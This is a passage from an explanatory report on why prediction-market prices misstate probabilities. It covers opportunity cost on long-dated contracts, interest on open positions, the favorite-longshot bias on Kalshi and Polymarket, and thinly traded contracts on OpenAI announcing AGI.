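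This range extends less than 1 cent below the true probability but almost 17 cents above it, because betting on an unlikely event is cheap and betting against it is expensive. If YES cost 4.5 cents, half a cent too little, its buyers would expect to gain 11.1%, nearly the same return as NO buyers expect when YES costs 10 cents too much. For an event with a 95% chance, the range runs from 78.2 to 95.9 cents, so nearly all of it is below the true probability. At 50%, it is symmetrical, from 41.1 to 58.9 cents.

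The range is always 1 − 1/*G* wide, which here is 17.7 cents. A YES and a NO contract together cost $1, but to someone who can earn 5% a year, the $1 that the pair pays out in four years is worth 82.3 cents today. Together, the two buyers therefore overpay by 17.7 cents, and the price of YES determines how they split it.

| Time until settlement | Uncorrected prices if traders could earn 5% elsewhere | Uncorrected prices if traders could earn 10% elsewhere |
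|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.0¢ to 5.4¢ | 5.0¢ to 5.8¢ |
| 1 year | 4.8¢ to 9.5¢ | 4.5¢ to 13.6¢ |
| 4 years | 4.1¢ to 21.8¢ | 3.4¢ to 35.1¢ |
| 10 years | 3.1¢ to 41.7¢ | 1.9¢ to 63.4¢ |

*All rows assume a true probability of 5%.*

Opportunity cost lets enthusiasts keep the price at the top of this range, though it doesn't push the price there. In the market described earlier, where most traders put the probability at 30% and the informed ones put it at 5%, the informed traders needed 96% of the money to bring the price down to 6 cents. If the contract takes four years to settle, they stop betting once the price falls to 21.8 cents, however much money they have.

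Informed traders could sell before settlement, but this helps only if the price falls soon. The highest YES price they will tolerate is 21.8 cents with four years left, 17.9 with three, 13.8 with two and 9.5 with one. Someone who buys NO at the start and sells a year later, when the YES price has fallen to the next of these levels, earns the same 5% that was available elsewhere. If the price followed this path, anyone who read it as a probability would see the chance of the event fall by more than half in three years, although no trader had changed their mind.

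Questions about whether AGI will arrive by a given year are especially unattractive to people who would bet against it, because a NO bet can't pay out before the deadline, while a YES bet can pay out as soon as AGI arrives. People who bet NO also need the exchange to survive until the deadline. *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets*, a comparison of Intrade with the British betting exchange Betfair, mentions fears that one of the two exchanges might close. A 2% chance each year of losing the money because the exchange closes would raise the upper limit in the four-year example from 21.8 to 27.9 cents.

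Metaculus and expert panels avoid this problem, because their forecasters don't have to tie up any money.

### How far prices move toward 50%

The range shows which errors can last, but not where the price will settle within it. Two models predict that the price will settle too close to 50%.

In Antweiler's *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012), traders compare a contract with outside investments, and opportunity cost keeps some of them out of the market. It also discourages bets against an unlikely event more than bets on it, because betting against it ties up more money. When YES costs 20 cents, a NO buyer ties up four times as much per contract as a YES buyer. The price therefore settles above the average probability traders assign to the event.

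Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, assume impatience instead of outside investments, meaning that traders value money less the later it comes. The traders are also indifferent to risk and stake their whole budgets, as in Manski's model.

Suppose these traders want an expected payout of at least $1.10 for each dollar they stake, and YES costs 20 cents. Anyone whose probability is between 12% and 22% then stays out. If beliefs were spread evenly around the price, this would reduce demand for YES and NO by the same number of contracts. Four times as many NO buyers (those between 12% and 20%) as YES buyers (those between 20% and 22%) would stay out, but a dollar buys four times as many YES contracts at 20 cents as NO contracts at 80 cents.

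The price rises only if beliefs just below 20% are more common than beliefs just above it. This is usually true when most people think the event is unlikely. Page and Clemen proved the result for slight impatience and confirmed it for stronger impatience by simulating markets of 10,000 traders.

They then tested the prediction on 1,787 Intrade markets that opened between 2002 and 2007, with more than 500,000 transactions. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. Errors were larger in political markets, where the frequencies at those prices were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained. Markets with more trading were not significantly better calibrated.

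Only patient traders could have profited from the bias. Page and Clemen tested a rule on the later half of their markets, buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every contract priced below. It returned 9.55% on average, but that gain disappears for a trader who discounts future money by 25% a year.

Unlikely events can also be overpriced for reasons unrelated to waiting, but the bias grows with time, which fits opportunity cost well. However, Intrade's users kept trading at prices very close to 0 and 100 cents, and those prices were fairly accurate, even though the model implies that people should stop trading there because even a certain win isn't worth the wait. Page and Clemen suggest that some of these traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price.

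The longest market in the study lasted 649 days, so the data can't show how large the bias becomes over a decade. The bias might not keep growing as the simple formula implies. Extending the fitted curve to two years gives errors of more than 30 percentage points for events with a true chance of 5% or 95%, which is hard to believe.

Markets can be useful at long horizons despite this bias. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, compared the Iowa markets with 964 polls from five presidential elections. The market was closer to the final result 74% of the time, and also beat the polls more than 100 days before the election. But the Iowa contracts in the study paid according to each candidate's share of the vote, so their prices were mostly near 50 cents, where opportunity cost produces little bias.

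### Paying interest on open positions

Exchanges can reduce the opportunity cost by paying interest on money that traders have already bet. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024. In *Great deal. Bad graphic design*, it announced a rate of 4.05% a year on both cash and open positions. Kalshi now pays 3.50% to eligible users in the United States whose monthly balance averages at least $250.

Polymarket introduced a similar 4% reward in September 2025 and said it aimed to keep "long-term pricing accurate". It pays the reward only on selected questions. None of the thirteen questions on its list in March 2026 was about AI; all were about elections, political leaders or the war in Ukraine.

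Suppose the informed traders in the four-year example receive 4% interest and spend it on more of the same contract. Each contract they start with becomes 1.17 contracts by settlement, so the interest effectively raises the payout. Their opportunity cost is then only the difference between 5% and 4%. *G* falls from 1.2155 to (1.05/1.04)⁴, or 1.039, and the range shrinks from 4.1–21.8 cents to 4.8–8.6 cents. At Kalshi's current rate, the upper limit would be 10.3 cents.

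This calculation slightly overstates the policy's benefit. The exchanges pay interest on a position's current market value, so a trader whose contracts fall from 50 to 25 cents earns half as much interest as before. Interest at the level of a savings account also does little for traders who could earn more elsewhere. For a trader who could earn 10% a year elsewhere, the upper limit is still 24 cents with 4% interest.

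The traders best able to correct a price may lose the most by waiting, because they may have much better uses for their money. Page and Clemen point out that a trader who makes 2% per trade would gain more than 10% from five trades in a row, but can't make those trades with money tied up in a long contract. Someone who could earn 20% a year on short-term questions wouldn't bet against the 5% event until YES cost 46 cents, even with interest. This assumes the trader could earn that return on all their money, which is doubtful for large accounts.

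Intrade had already paid interest at ordinary bank rates on balances above $20,000, but its longer-term markets were still biased. Page and Clemen thought the rate might need to be much higher than a bank's. Antweiler proposed that the exchange invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio, with returns that reflect how much risk each trader wants to take. A person who would otherwise hold stocks could then bet without giving up the return on stocks.

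### A simulated test of interest

Researchers can't yet measure how the new interest payments affect questions lasting several years, because too few such questions have opened and settled since the payments began. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) therefore simulates markets with language models as traders.

Each market had ten traders, all run by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and each trader had $10,000. Maresca told half of them that they had a high tolerance for risk and the other half that they had a medium tolerance. Every trader saw how often the event occurred in 200 random draws made with its true probability, which was either 5% or 95%. They traded for ten rounds and then invested their remaining cash.

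Half of the markets settled in four days, during which outside investments earned almost nothing. The other half settled in two years, during which a safe investment returned 8% in total and a risky one 20% on average. In each group, half of the markets paid traders interest at the safe rate on the value of their contracts. Each of the four combinations had 100 markets.

| Result at the end of trading | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
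|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of price from true probability | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | 1.3¢ | 2.7¢ | 1.1¢ | 2.3¢ |
| Total trading volume | $135,000 | $120,000 | $144,000 | $157,000 |

Without interest, the longer wait increased the average error by 0.72 percentage points. Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model had predicted an increase of about 6 points, with a 5% event trading at 11.5 cents. Interest cut the 0.72-point increase by 83%, to 0.12 points. It had a much larger effect on participation, raising the share of wealth in long contracts from 17% to 62%. Maresca concludes that earlier research may have exaggerated how much long horizons affect accuracy, and that interest helps mainly by bringing more money into the market.

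The finding about participation convincingly describes these simulated traders, but the finding about accuracy is less secure. The 0.72 points measure how much further prices were from the truth in either direction, so they may include noise as well as bias. The figure also depends on using the price of the last trade. When Maresca used the midpoint between the buying and selling prices, the increase at the end of trading was 0.40 points, and neither this increase nor the reduction from paying interest was statistically significant.

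The small error is also expected given how Maresca set up the market. With 200 draws each, nearly all the traders had beliefs within a few points of the truth. If they could earn 8% elsewhere over the two years, they would have had no reason to correct any price between 4.6 and 12 cents for the 5% event. But no group of traders believed the probability was 30%, or bought YES for excitement, so nothing pushed the price toward 12 cents and kept it there. Maresca argues that near-rational traders give a cleaner test of opportunity cost. This setup does show how much error opportunity cost causes by itself, but it doesn't test how far enthusiasts can move the price when informed people would rather invest elsewhere.

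Maresca also suggests that part of the bias in real long-term markets may be legitimate uncertainty about distant events. But uncertainty alone can't explain Page and Clemen's results, because market prices can be well calibrated even when traders know little about the future.

### A nearly impossible event at 3 cents

In March 2025, Polymarket opened a contract that would pay if Jesus Christ returned that year. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that people traded more than $100,000 of it in three days and that the price settled at 3 cents. Hardly any trader thought the true chance was near 3%.

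Opportunity cost explains why nobody corrected the price. Pushing YES down to 1 cent would have required more than $1 million, locked up until the end of the year for a return of about 1%. Even with YES at 3 cents, a NO buyer paid 97 cents to receive a dollar nine months later, a return of about 4.1% a year. One-year US Treasury bills paid about 4%, so a trader who was certain of NO but could buy those bills instead would stop betting when YES fell to 2.9 cents.

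The contract for the following year fits almost as well. CryptoSlate's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* showed YES at 2.1 cents on June 12, 2026. Buying NO at 97.9 cents would have earned about 3.9% a year until the end of December. According to PBS's *What Prediction Markets Don't Want You to Know* (2026), insiders jokingly call the contract the "Jesus bond".

NO buyers sometimes did better than this. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) put total bets on the 2025 contract at $3.3 million. The extra return over Treasury bills may have compensated buyers for the trouble of moving money into cryptocurrency and the risk of losing it.

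The YES purchases are harder to explain. Some buyers may have been believers or may have enjoyed the joke, and others may have hoped that Polymarket would settle the question incorrectly. The LessWrong post favors the explanation that YES buyers expected NO holders to need their cash later in the year.

Suppose a trader buys NO for 97 cents in March. In November, the trader sees a much better bet on the New York mayoral election but has no cash left. Selling NO for 95 cents loses 2 cents but frees the rest for that bet. A person who bought YES for 3 cents can then sell it for 5, a gain of 67%, without believing the event would happen.

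The post gives a precedent from the 2024 election. In late October, a contract on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky, a safely Republican state, traded at about 0.3 cents. It rose to about 1.5 cents on election day because people who had bet against Harris wanted cash for other election bets. Anyone who bought at the lower price and sold at the higher one ended up with about five times their money, although Harris's chance of winning Kentucky had not improved.

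Demand for cash probably does not fully explain the Jesus contract. A commenter on the post relayed a remark by a leading Manifold user who knew the largest YES holders. This user said the holders were very smart and that the need for cash was part of their reasoning, but they also wanted the rewards Polymarket pays for posting offers. At prices below 10 cents, traders had to post offers to both buy and sell to earn those rewards, even if the event was impossible.

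In February 2026, YES on the next year's contract rose from about 2.5 to 4.7 cents for another reason. *When Derivatives Distort The Odds On Polymarket, Fake News Follows* (Edelstein, 2026) traces the rise to a second market, which would pay if the price in the first was above 5 cents at a set time. Traders bought YES in the first market to win their bets in the second. The price never reached 5 cents, but Polymarket advertised the increase as a change in the odds.

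Any one-year contract on an unlikely event can trade at a few cents for these reasons. A price of 3 or 4 cents for YES on AGI arriving within a year is therefore very little evidence that any trader thinks it could happen.

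## Why unlikely outcomes are often overpriced

Contracts on unlikely events tend to be overpriced even when they settle within days, so the long wait for a payout can't be the only cause. Economists call the general pattern the favorite–longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely outcomes (longshots) cost more than they are worth and bets on likely outcomes (favorites) cost less. Anyone who reads these prices as probabilities will overestimate the chance of unlikely events and underestimate the chance of likely ones.

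### From racetracks to exchanges

Bets on longshots return far less on average than bets on favorites (*The Favorite Longshot Midas*, 2018). Richard Griffith described this pattern in American horse racing in 1949, and Richard Thaler and William Ziemba reviewed the evidence in 1988. Most of that evidence comes from parimutuel betting, in which all bets on a race go into one pool. The track keeps a cut, and the people who backed the winner share the rest in proportion to their stakes. A horse that attracts 5% of the money therefore has an implied chance of 5%. Since 1988, racetrack betting has become more like a financial market. Ziemba's *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets* (2023) describes professional syndicates that use optimization models and operate as hedge funds.

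To look for the bias on an exchange, researchers group contracts by price and calculate what buyers in each group earned. Suppose 100 people each buy one YES contract at 5 cents, and three of the contracts pay out $1 each. The buyers spend $5 and receive $3, a loss of 40%. The people on the other side spend $95 on NO contracts and receive $97, a gain of 2.1%. The price was wrong by only 2 percentage points, so a small error in probability can cause a large percentage loss on longshots.

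### How large the bias is on Kalshi

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. They recorded each contract's final price and, where there had been trading, its price at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. Counting the YES and NO sides separately gave them 313,972 prices.

People who bought at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money after fees. A 60% loss on 5-cent contracts means that they won about 2% of the time. People who bought above 50 cents made small gains, which were statistically significant above 70 cents.

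Opportunity cost can explain almost none of this bias. If traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere, and a contract settles in ten days, the range of prices that nobody has reason to correct is only 0.13 cents wide. Heavier trading didn't remove the bias, which was somewhat stronger in the least-traded fifth of contracts but about equally strong across the other four fifths.

Bürgi and colleagues see some evidence that the bias is shrinking. They fitted a straight line relating the price of a YES contract to the buyer's profit. A steeper line means a stronger bias, and the slope fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in the first four months of 2025. But it had been almost as low in 2022, at 0.023, before rising.

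The fitted lines also show that pricing improved only for expensive contracts. In 2024, a YES contract at 95 cents won about 2.8 percentage points more often than its price implied, but in 2025 the gap was only 0.1 points. Cheap YES contracts, the kind that matter for early AGI or catastrophe, remained as overpriced as before. In 2024, YES at 5 cents won 1.6 points less often than its price implied, and in 2025 it won 1.7 points less often.

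### Makers, takers and fees

Every trade on Kalshi has a maker, who posts an offer, and a taker, who accepts it. The average return per contract, after fees, was −9.6% for makers and −31.5% for takers. Both averages can be negative because they give a 5-cent contract as much weight as a 95-cent one. In the example above, the buyers' 40% loss and the sellers' 2.1% gain average to −19%, although the sellers gained the same $2 that the buyers lost.

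Bürgi and colleagues explain the gap between makers and takers with a model in which traders choose their role according to their beliefs. Suppose a trader can buy YES immediately at 8 cents, plus a fee of half a cent, or post an offer to buy at 5 cents that has a 60% chance of finding a seller. A trader who puts the probability at 10% expects to make 1.5 cents by buying now and 3 cents (60% of 5 cents) by posting, and so becomes a maker. A trader who puts it at 20% expects 11.5 cents from buying now and 9 cents from posting, and so becomes a taker. Traders who put the probability above about 14% do better as takers.

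Takers therefore have more extreme beliefs than makers and pay worse prices. If the true probability is 5%, the taker in this example loses 41% on average, and the maker breaks even.

But this sorting alone can't explain why makers also lose money on cheap contracts. If traders' beliefs were right on average, the model predicts that makers would earn their highest returns on those contracts. To match the data, Bürgi and colleagues had to assume that the average belief is closer to 50% than the true probability is. In the best-fitting versions of the model, the average belief is 6% to 12% of the way from the true probability to 50%. With their preferred value of 9%, traders on average put a 5% event at about 9% and a 95% event at about 91%.

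This is good evidence that a modest error in beliefs is enough to produce large losses, but it doesn't measure that error precisely. In the model, traders disagree equally about every event, with a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points, so about a fifth of them would put the probability of a 5% event below zero. The model also treats YES and NO symmetrically, so it can't represent a preference for betting that things will happen.

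Fees made the losses worse but account for a small part of them. During the period of the study, Kalshi charged takers $0.07 × *q*(1 − *q*) per contract, where *q* is the price in dollars, and charged makers nothing. The fee is a third of a cent at both 5 cents and 95 cents, which is 6.7% of the lower price and 0.35% of the higher one. Since April 2025, Kalshi has also charged makers in some markets.

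Fees can also keep a price wrong, because traders gain nothing by correcting an error smaller than the fee. *Parallax and Tax* (2019) uses this idea to model the racetrack bias. Noise traders overbet longshots, arbitrageurs back the favorites, and some of the bias survives because the arbitrageurs pay fees. On Kalshi, fees can keep a 5-cent contract mispriced by about a third of a cent, much less than the 1.6 or 1.7 cents in the fitted lines for 2024 and 2025.

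Makers who bought favorites, at 50 cents or more, earned 2.6% on average, often within days. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that professional investors didn't pursue these returns because the markets were too small, with the median contract attracting only $8,982 in total. The returns were also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 33%, and few traders may have known about the pattern before researchers published it.

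### A preference for YES

Some apparent favorite–longshot bias may be a preference for YES. Jonathan Becker's *The Microstructure of Wealth Transfer in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that takers on Kalshi overpay for YES, and that YES contracts do worse than NO contracts across the whole range of prices. Becker calls the cost to takers an "optimism tax".

In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) show that this tax depends heavily on what the market is about. They divided 478,167 Kalshi markets into two groups. "Single-name" markets concern one company or person, such as whether a chief executive will leave or what someone will say on an earnings call. "Broad-based" markets concern things like inflation, stock indexes and the price of Bitcoin.

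In single-name markets, the average price of YES was 4.5 percentage points above the rate at which the events happened. YES was overpriced at every price level, including above 50 cents, and most overpriced in the middle of the range. Contracts priced at 40 to 49 cents settled as YES only 37% of the time. In broad-based markets, the average error was 0.2 points.

The problem is not fading as Kalshi grows. Bartlett and O'Hara compared how often takers in single-name markets lost with how often they would have lost if their choice of side were unrelated to the outcome. The difference was near zero through most of 2024 and reached 10 to 18 percentage points by early 2026.

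A trader could profit from this overpricing by selling YES in every single-name market. Bartlett and O'Hara estimate that makers who only sold YES would have earned $9.9 million, more than twice the $4.6 million that makers earned from trading on both sides. But their profits would have varied more than three times as much from market to market. The worst fifth of markets for this strategy all settled as YES, and some of the buyers in them probably knew the event would happen. Makers who also buy YES from pessimists have some protection against such losses, so trading on both sides is a safer way to profit from the optimism, but it leaves much of the overpricing in place.

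However, traders don't favor YES in every kind of market. *Crowds Believe in You* found that markets on people's own futures overstated the chance of the named outcome by 4.4 percentage points, while markets on external events were close to calibrated. In the first day of trading on external events, people moved prices 4.5 points toward NO. When a market on someone's own future named an outcome the person didn't want, traders lowered the price by 6.4 points. Traders may therefore favor outcomes they hope for or find exciting, and this preference may not apply equally to a contract on an AI catastrophe.

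### Polymarket and the problem of averaging

There is more evidence from Polymarket, but it is less consistent. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used 588 million trades made by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned, before fees, if the buyer had held the contract until it settled. Purchases include both YES and NO contracts, so buying NO at 8 cents counts as buying a longshot.

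Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% of the money spent on them. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%, so this result alone doesn't establish that longshots lose money. When every contract was weighted equally, the loss was 6.3%, with an interval of 4.2% to 8.4%. But when related contracts were grouped by event and every event was weighted equally, the same purchases gained 4.1%. Purchases at 90 cents or more made money by all three methods, but always less than 1%.

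The average return to longshot buyers can change sign depending on whether it is taken over contracts or events. Suppose one event has a single contract, on which longshot buyers gain 40%. Another event has nine contracts, such as one for each candidate for a job, and longshot buyers lose 30% on each. The average over the ten contracts is a loss of 23%, but the average over the two events is a gain of 5%.

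Fewer than 1% of the Polymarket events in the study had more than 25 contracts, but they contained 15% of the contracts with longshot purchases, and their longshots lost 34% on average. Giving these events less weight raises the overall return on longshots. Weighting by dollars spent lowers it again, because people spent more on longshots in events where longshots did badly.

The choice of 10 cents as the boundary for a longshot also matters.

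| Purchases at prices below | Return by dollars spent | Return by contract | Return by event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5¢ | −17.9% | −0.5% | +8.0% |
| 10¢ | −19.3% | −6.3% | +4.1% |
| 15¢ | −15.2% | −11.5% | −1.0% |
| 20¢ | −8.9% | −14.9% | −4.9% |

When the cutoff for longshots is 20 cents, they lose money by every method, which makes the bias more credible than the 10-cent results alone would. But the results by contract also depend heavily on which contracts are included. Leaving out those scheduled to close in the sample's last 90 days turns the 6.3% loss into a 31% gain, while the loss by dollars grows to 24%.

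Returns can also mislead people who want probabilities. Suppose a 9-cent contract wins 10% of the time and a 1-cent contract wins 0.5% of the time. Buyers gain 11% on the first and lose 50% on the second, an average loss of 19%, but the prices are too low by an average of a quarter of a percentage point. With every contract weighted equally, purchases below 10 cents on Polymarket also lost money on average, but they paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied.

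The errors in probability were much larger in the middle of the price range. Contracts bought at 35 to 40 cents paid out 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those bought at 60 to 65 cents paid out 7.3 points more often. Below 10 cents, the average error in each one-cent price band was about half a point or less.

The bias also varied by subject.

| Category | Longshots, by contract | Longshots, by dollars | Favorites, by contract | Favorites, by dollars |
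|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech | −20.7% | −18.9%† | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% | +1.0% | +1.4% |
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% | +0.6% | +0.5% |
| Culture | −26.5% | −18.8%† | +0.7% | +0.8% |
| Finance | −2.6%† | −72.4% | +0.1%† | +1.8% |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% | +0.5% | 0.0%† |
| Sports | +2.4%† | +18.1%† | −0.2% | +0.1%† |

*Longshots are purchases below 10 cents and favorites are purchases at 90 cents or more. † marks results whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.*

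Tech is the closest category to AI, and the bias appears there on both sides. Longshots lost about a fifth of the money by either method, although the result by dollars is too uncertain to rule out no loss. But Tech accounts for only 1.1% of the spending and covers much more than AI. Tech events have an average of 4.2 contracts, and at least half have only one, so grouping by event could change the result here too.

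### Testing the explanations

The oldest explanation is that people overestimate small probabilities, treating a 2% chance as if it were 5%. A rival explanation is that they judge the odds correctly but enjoy a small chance of a large win, as lottery players do. Both predict that unlikely outcomes will be overpriced, so we can't tell from the prices of simple bets which is right.

*Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) uses compound bets to test whether people overpay for longshots because they misjudge probabilities or because they enjoy risk. In an exacta, for example, the bettor has to name the first two horses in the right order. A good explanation of why people overpay for a longshot to win should also explain the prices of these more complicated bets. The model in which people misjudge probabilities explained them better.

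*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found similar overpricing in Kalshi parlays, which pay only if several sports outcomes all occur. If the outcomes are in different games, the fair price is roughly the product of the separate prices, but parlays generally cost more than that.

However, misjudged probabilities don't explain the Polymarket results well. If people mainly exaggerate small chances, the largest errors should be at the lowest prices, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found them at mid-range prices. The bias was also absent from single sports contracts, although a general weakness in judging probabilities should appear there too.

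A taste for risk is also an imperfect explanation. If it drives the bias, some people should buy longshots repeatedly, and some do, but they lose at about the same rate as other buyers. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe identified the 10% of accounts with the strongest tendency to buy longshots over the previous six months. In the following month, these accounts made 26.6% of longshot purchases by dollar value. They lost 22.0% on those purchases, compared with 20.3% for other accounts. Their share of the losses, 22.6%, was slightly smaller than their share of the purchases.

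This makes it unlikely that a fixed group of gamblers bears most of the cost. It is weaker evidence against a general taste for risk, because occasional buyers may enjoy longshots too, and everyone who buys the same contract at the same price gets the same return, whatever their motive.

Inexperience doesn't fully explain the losses either, since even the most experienced fifth of accounts lost 21.6% on longshots, compared with 38.3% for the least experienced fifth. Some experienced traders may be buying longshots to resell. In a sample of longshots bought through posted offers, the contracts traded at prices averaging 7% higher both an hour and a day later, even though holding them to settlement would have lost 36%. But not every buyer could have sold at those higher prices.

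Fees and tied-up cash could also help explain why longshots are overpriced. Longshots on Polymarket lost money even in markets that reported no fees, so fees can't be necessary for the bias. The average loss in those markets was 5.2% per contract and 20.8% when weighted by dollars, although the dollar-weighted result is too uncertain to rule out zero.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tested the role of cash by comparing events with and without shared collateral. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win. A trader who thinks all three are overpriced and wants to sell YES on each would normally have to put up $3 to create the contracts. Only one can pay out, so $1 covers all three, and Polymarket allows traders to put up only $1 in some events. If tied-up cash sustains the bias, longshots should lose less in those events, but they lost more, at 7.8% against 5.9% by contract and 25.8% against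 9.8% by dollars.

This counts against a simple version of the cash explanation but doesn't refute it. Shared collateral is only possible when an event has several competing outcomes. Events with shared collateral averaged almost six contracts with longshot purchases, while the others averaged two. Events with very many contracts had especially poor longshot returns, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between the events rather than the effect of shared collateral. Most of the contracts also settled quickly, so tying up cash in them cost little. Over longer periods, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found a stronger favorite–longshot pattern in every subject it covered.

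Unlikely outcomes may also be overpriced because traders disagree. In Manski's model, the price equals the share of the money on YES. Suppose the true probability is 5%, half the money belongs to people who put it above 5%, and a tenth belongs to people who put it above 10%. The price is then 10 cents, twice the true probability, even though the median belief, weighted by money, is correct. For a 95% event, the same disagreement gives a price of 90 cents.

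Disagreement among traders could explain why habitual longshot buyers do no worse than others, since the most optimistic buyers are different people in each market. It could also explain why shared collateral doesn't help much, if it increases the buying power of optimists and pessimists equally. But the explanation depends on how people bet. If traders have log utility, the price is the average belief, and disagreement causes no bias unless that average is wrong. Bürgi and colleagues doubt that Kalshi's traders size their bets this way, since the median trade was only $35. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe consider disagreement consistent with their results, but they didn't test it.

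Two other explanations depend on features that Kalshi and Polymarket lack. Bookmakers who fear insiders may protect themselves by offering worse odds on longshots, but no bookmaker sets the prices on these exchanges. *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?* attributes the racetrack bias to bettors being unable to change their bets after seeing the final odds. If a horse attracts unexpectedly heavy betting, the people who bet on it probably knew something good about it, but the other bettors learn this too late to act on it. On an exchange, traders can respond to each new price.

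No single explanation fits all the evidence. Data on compound bets best support the idea that people misjudge probabilities, and disagreement among traders most easily explains the Polymarket results. Both can contribute at once, as in the Kalshi model.

### What this means for contracts on AI

If the usual pattern holds, a low price on early AGI or an AI catastrophe is more likely to be too high than too low. People's wide disagreement about AGI would make this worse. But the error in the probability is likely to be smaller than buyers' percentage losses suggest. On Polymarket, longshot buyers paid an average of 1.17 cents for contracts that were worth 0.94 cents, judging by their payouts. A correction of that size would do little to settle whether the risk of catastrophe is 1% or 0.01%.

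For very unlikely events, the smallest possible price may matter more. In the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi's prices were whole cents from 1 to 99. A contract on an event with a 0.1% chance therefore couldn't trade below 1 cent, which implies a 1% chance, ten times the actual probability.

The bias works in the opposite direction above 50 cents. Suppose a market offers contracts on AGI arriving by four dates, and the true probabilities are 5%, 30%, 70% and 90%. Prices with a favorite–longshot bias might be 7, 34, 66 and 88 cents, which overstate the chance of AGI by the two early dates and understate it by the two later ones. The date at which the probability reaches 50% hardly moves, but the forecast looks more uncertain than it should. Someone who assumed that enthusiasts inflate AI forecasts, and so corrected only the first two prices, would end up with a forecast that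 puts AGI too late.

Skeptics can overpay for longshots too. If YES on an AI system reaching some milestone this year costs 92 cents, a skeptic can buy NO for 8 cents. NO is then the longshot, so the bias would make it too expensive and the 92-cent price of YES too low.

A contract on whether a named AI company will release a model by June, or announce that it has built AGI, resembles Bartlett and O'Hara's single-name markets, where YES was too expensive even above 50 cents. If such a contract trades at 70 cents, the favorite–longshot bias suggests that the probability is higher than 70%, but the single-name markets are a closer match, so the probability is more likely lower. A contract on whether *anyone* will build AGI by a given date doesn't closely match either the single-name markets or the markets that show the favorite–longshot bias.

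## Markets on AGI with very little money in them

Most real-money contracts on AGI pay out when a company announces AGI, whether or not AGI has arrived. Kalshi registered a contract about OpenAI in January 2024. The regulator's register, the CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), lists it as "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that offers Kalshi's contracts, shows traders a title without the word "claim", *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* But the rules still pay YES if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI" by the deadline, and they name OpenAI as the source that verifies the outcome.

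Polymarket's version covers slightly more. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, which tracks trades on the exchange, reproduces the rules. YES pays if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announces by December 31, 2026 that it has created AGI. The main source is official information from OpenAI, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts. ClearMarket, which grades how clearly exchanges word their contracts, gives this one a C in *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* because the rules name several sources without specifying which prevails if they conflict.

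Kalshi also sells contracts on an announcement by any company, public or private. A start-up looking for publicity could presumably trigger a payout.

### What an announcement reveals about AGI

Let *a* be the chance that AGI arrives by the deadline, *h* the chance that the company announces it if it does, and *f* the chance that the company announces AGI if it doesn't. The fair price of YES is then

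*ah* + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and that OpenAI would announce it half the time if it arrived and 5% of the time if it didn't. For that trader, the fair price of a contract that pays $1 if OpenAI announces AGI is 5 + 4.5, or 9.5 cents. A second trader who gives AGI only a 2% chance, but puts the chance of an announcement without it at almost 9%, would get about the same price. The two could therefore agree on the price even though their estimates of the chance of AGI differ by a factor of five.

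The contract on OpenAI could also settle as NO even if AGI exists, because another company might build it first. A company may also have commercial or legal reasons to announce AGI early, or to avoid the term altogether. Someone who knows a lot about AI research but little about OpenAI's legal and marketing decisions therefore lacks some of the information needed to forecast this contract.

The people who know most about a company's coming announcement work there. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies are scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. The possibility of such bets discourages outsiders from selling YES, because the buyer may be an employee who has seen a draft of the press release.

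### A few hundred traders

By June 2026, 504 traders had put about $78,000 through Polymarket's 2026 contract in 3,371 transactions, an average of $23 each. Unfilled offers totaled $9,139. The 2024 version drew $907,000, according to Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?*, and the 2025 version drew $358,000, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*. The 2026 contract still had more than six months to run, so these totals aren't fully comparable, but it had clearly not shared in the growth of prediction markets.

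People do bet on AI when the question will be settled soon. A Polymarket question on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of June had drawn $1.82 million by the same point, 23 times as much. Bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million when Drew wrote.

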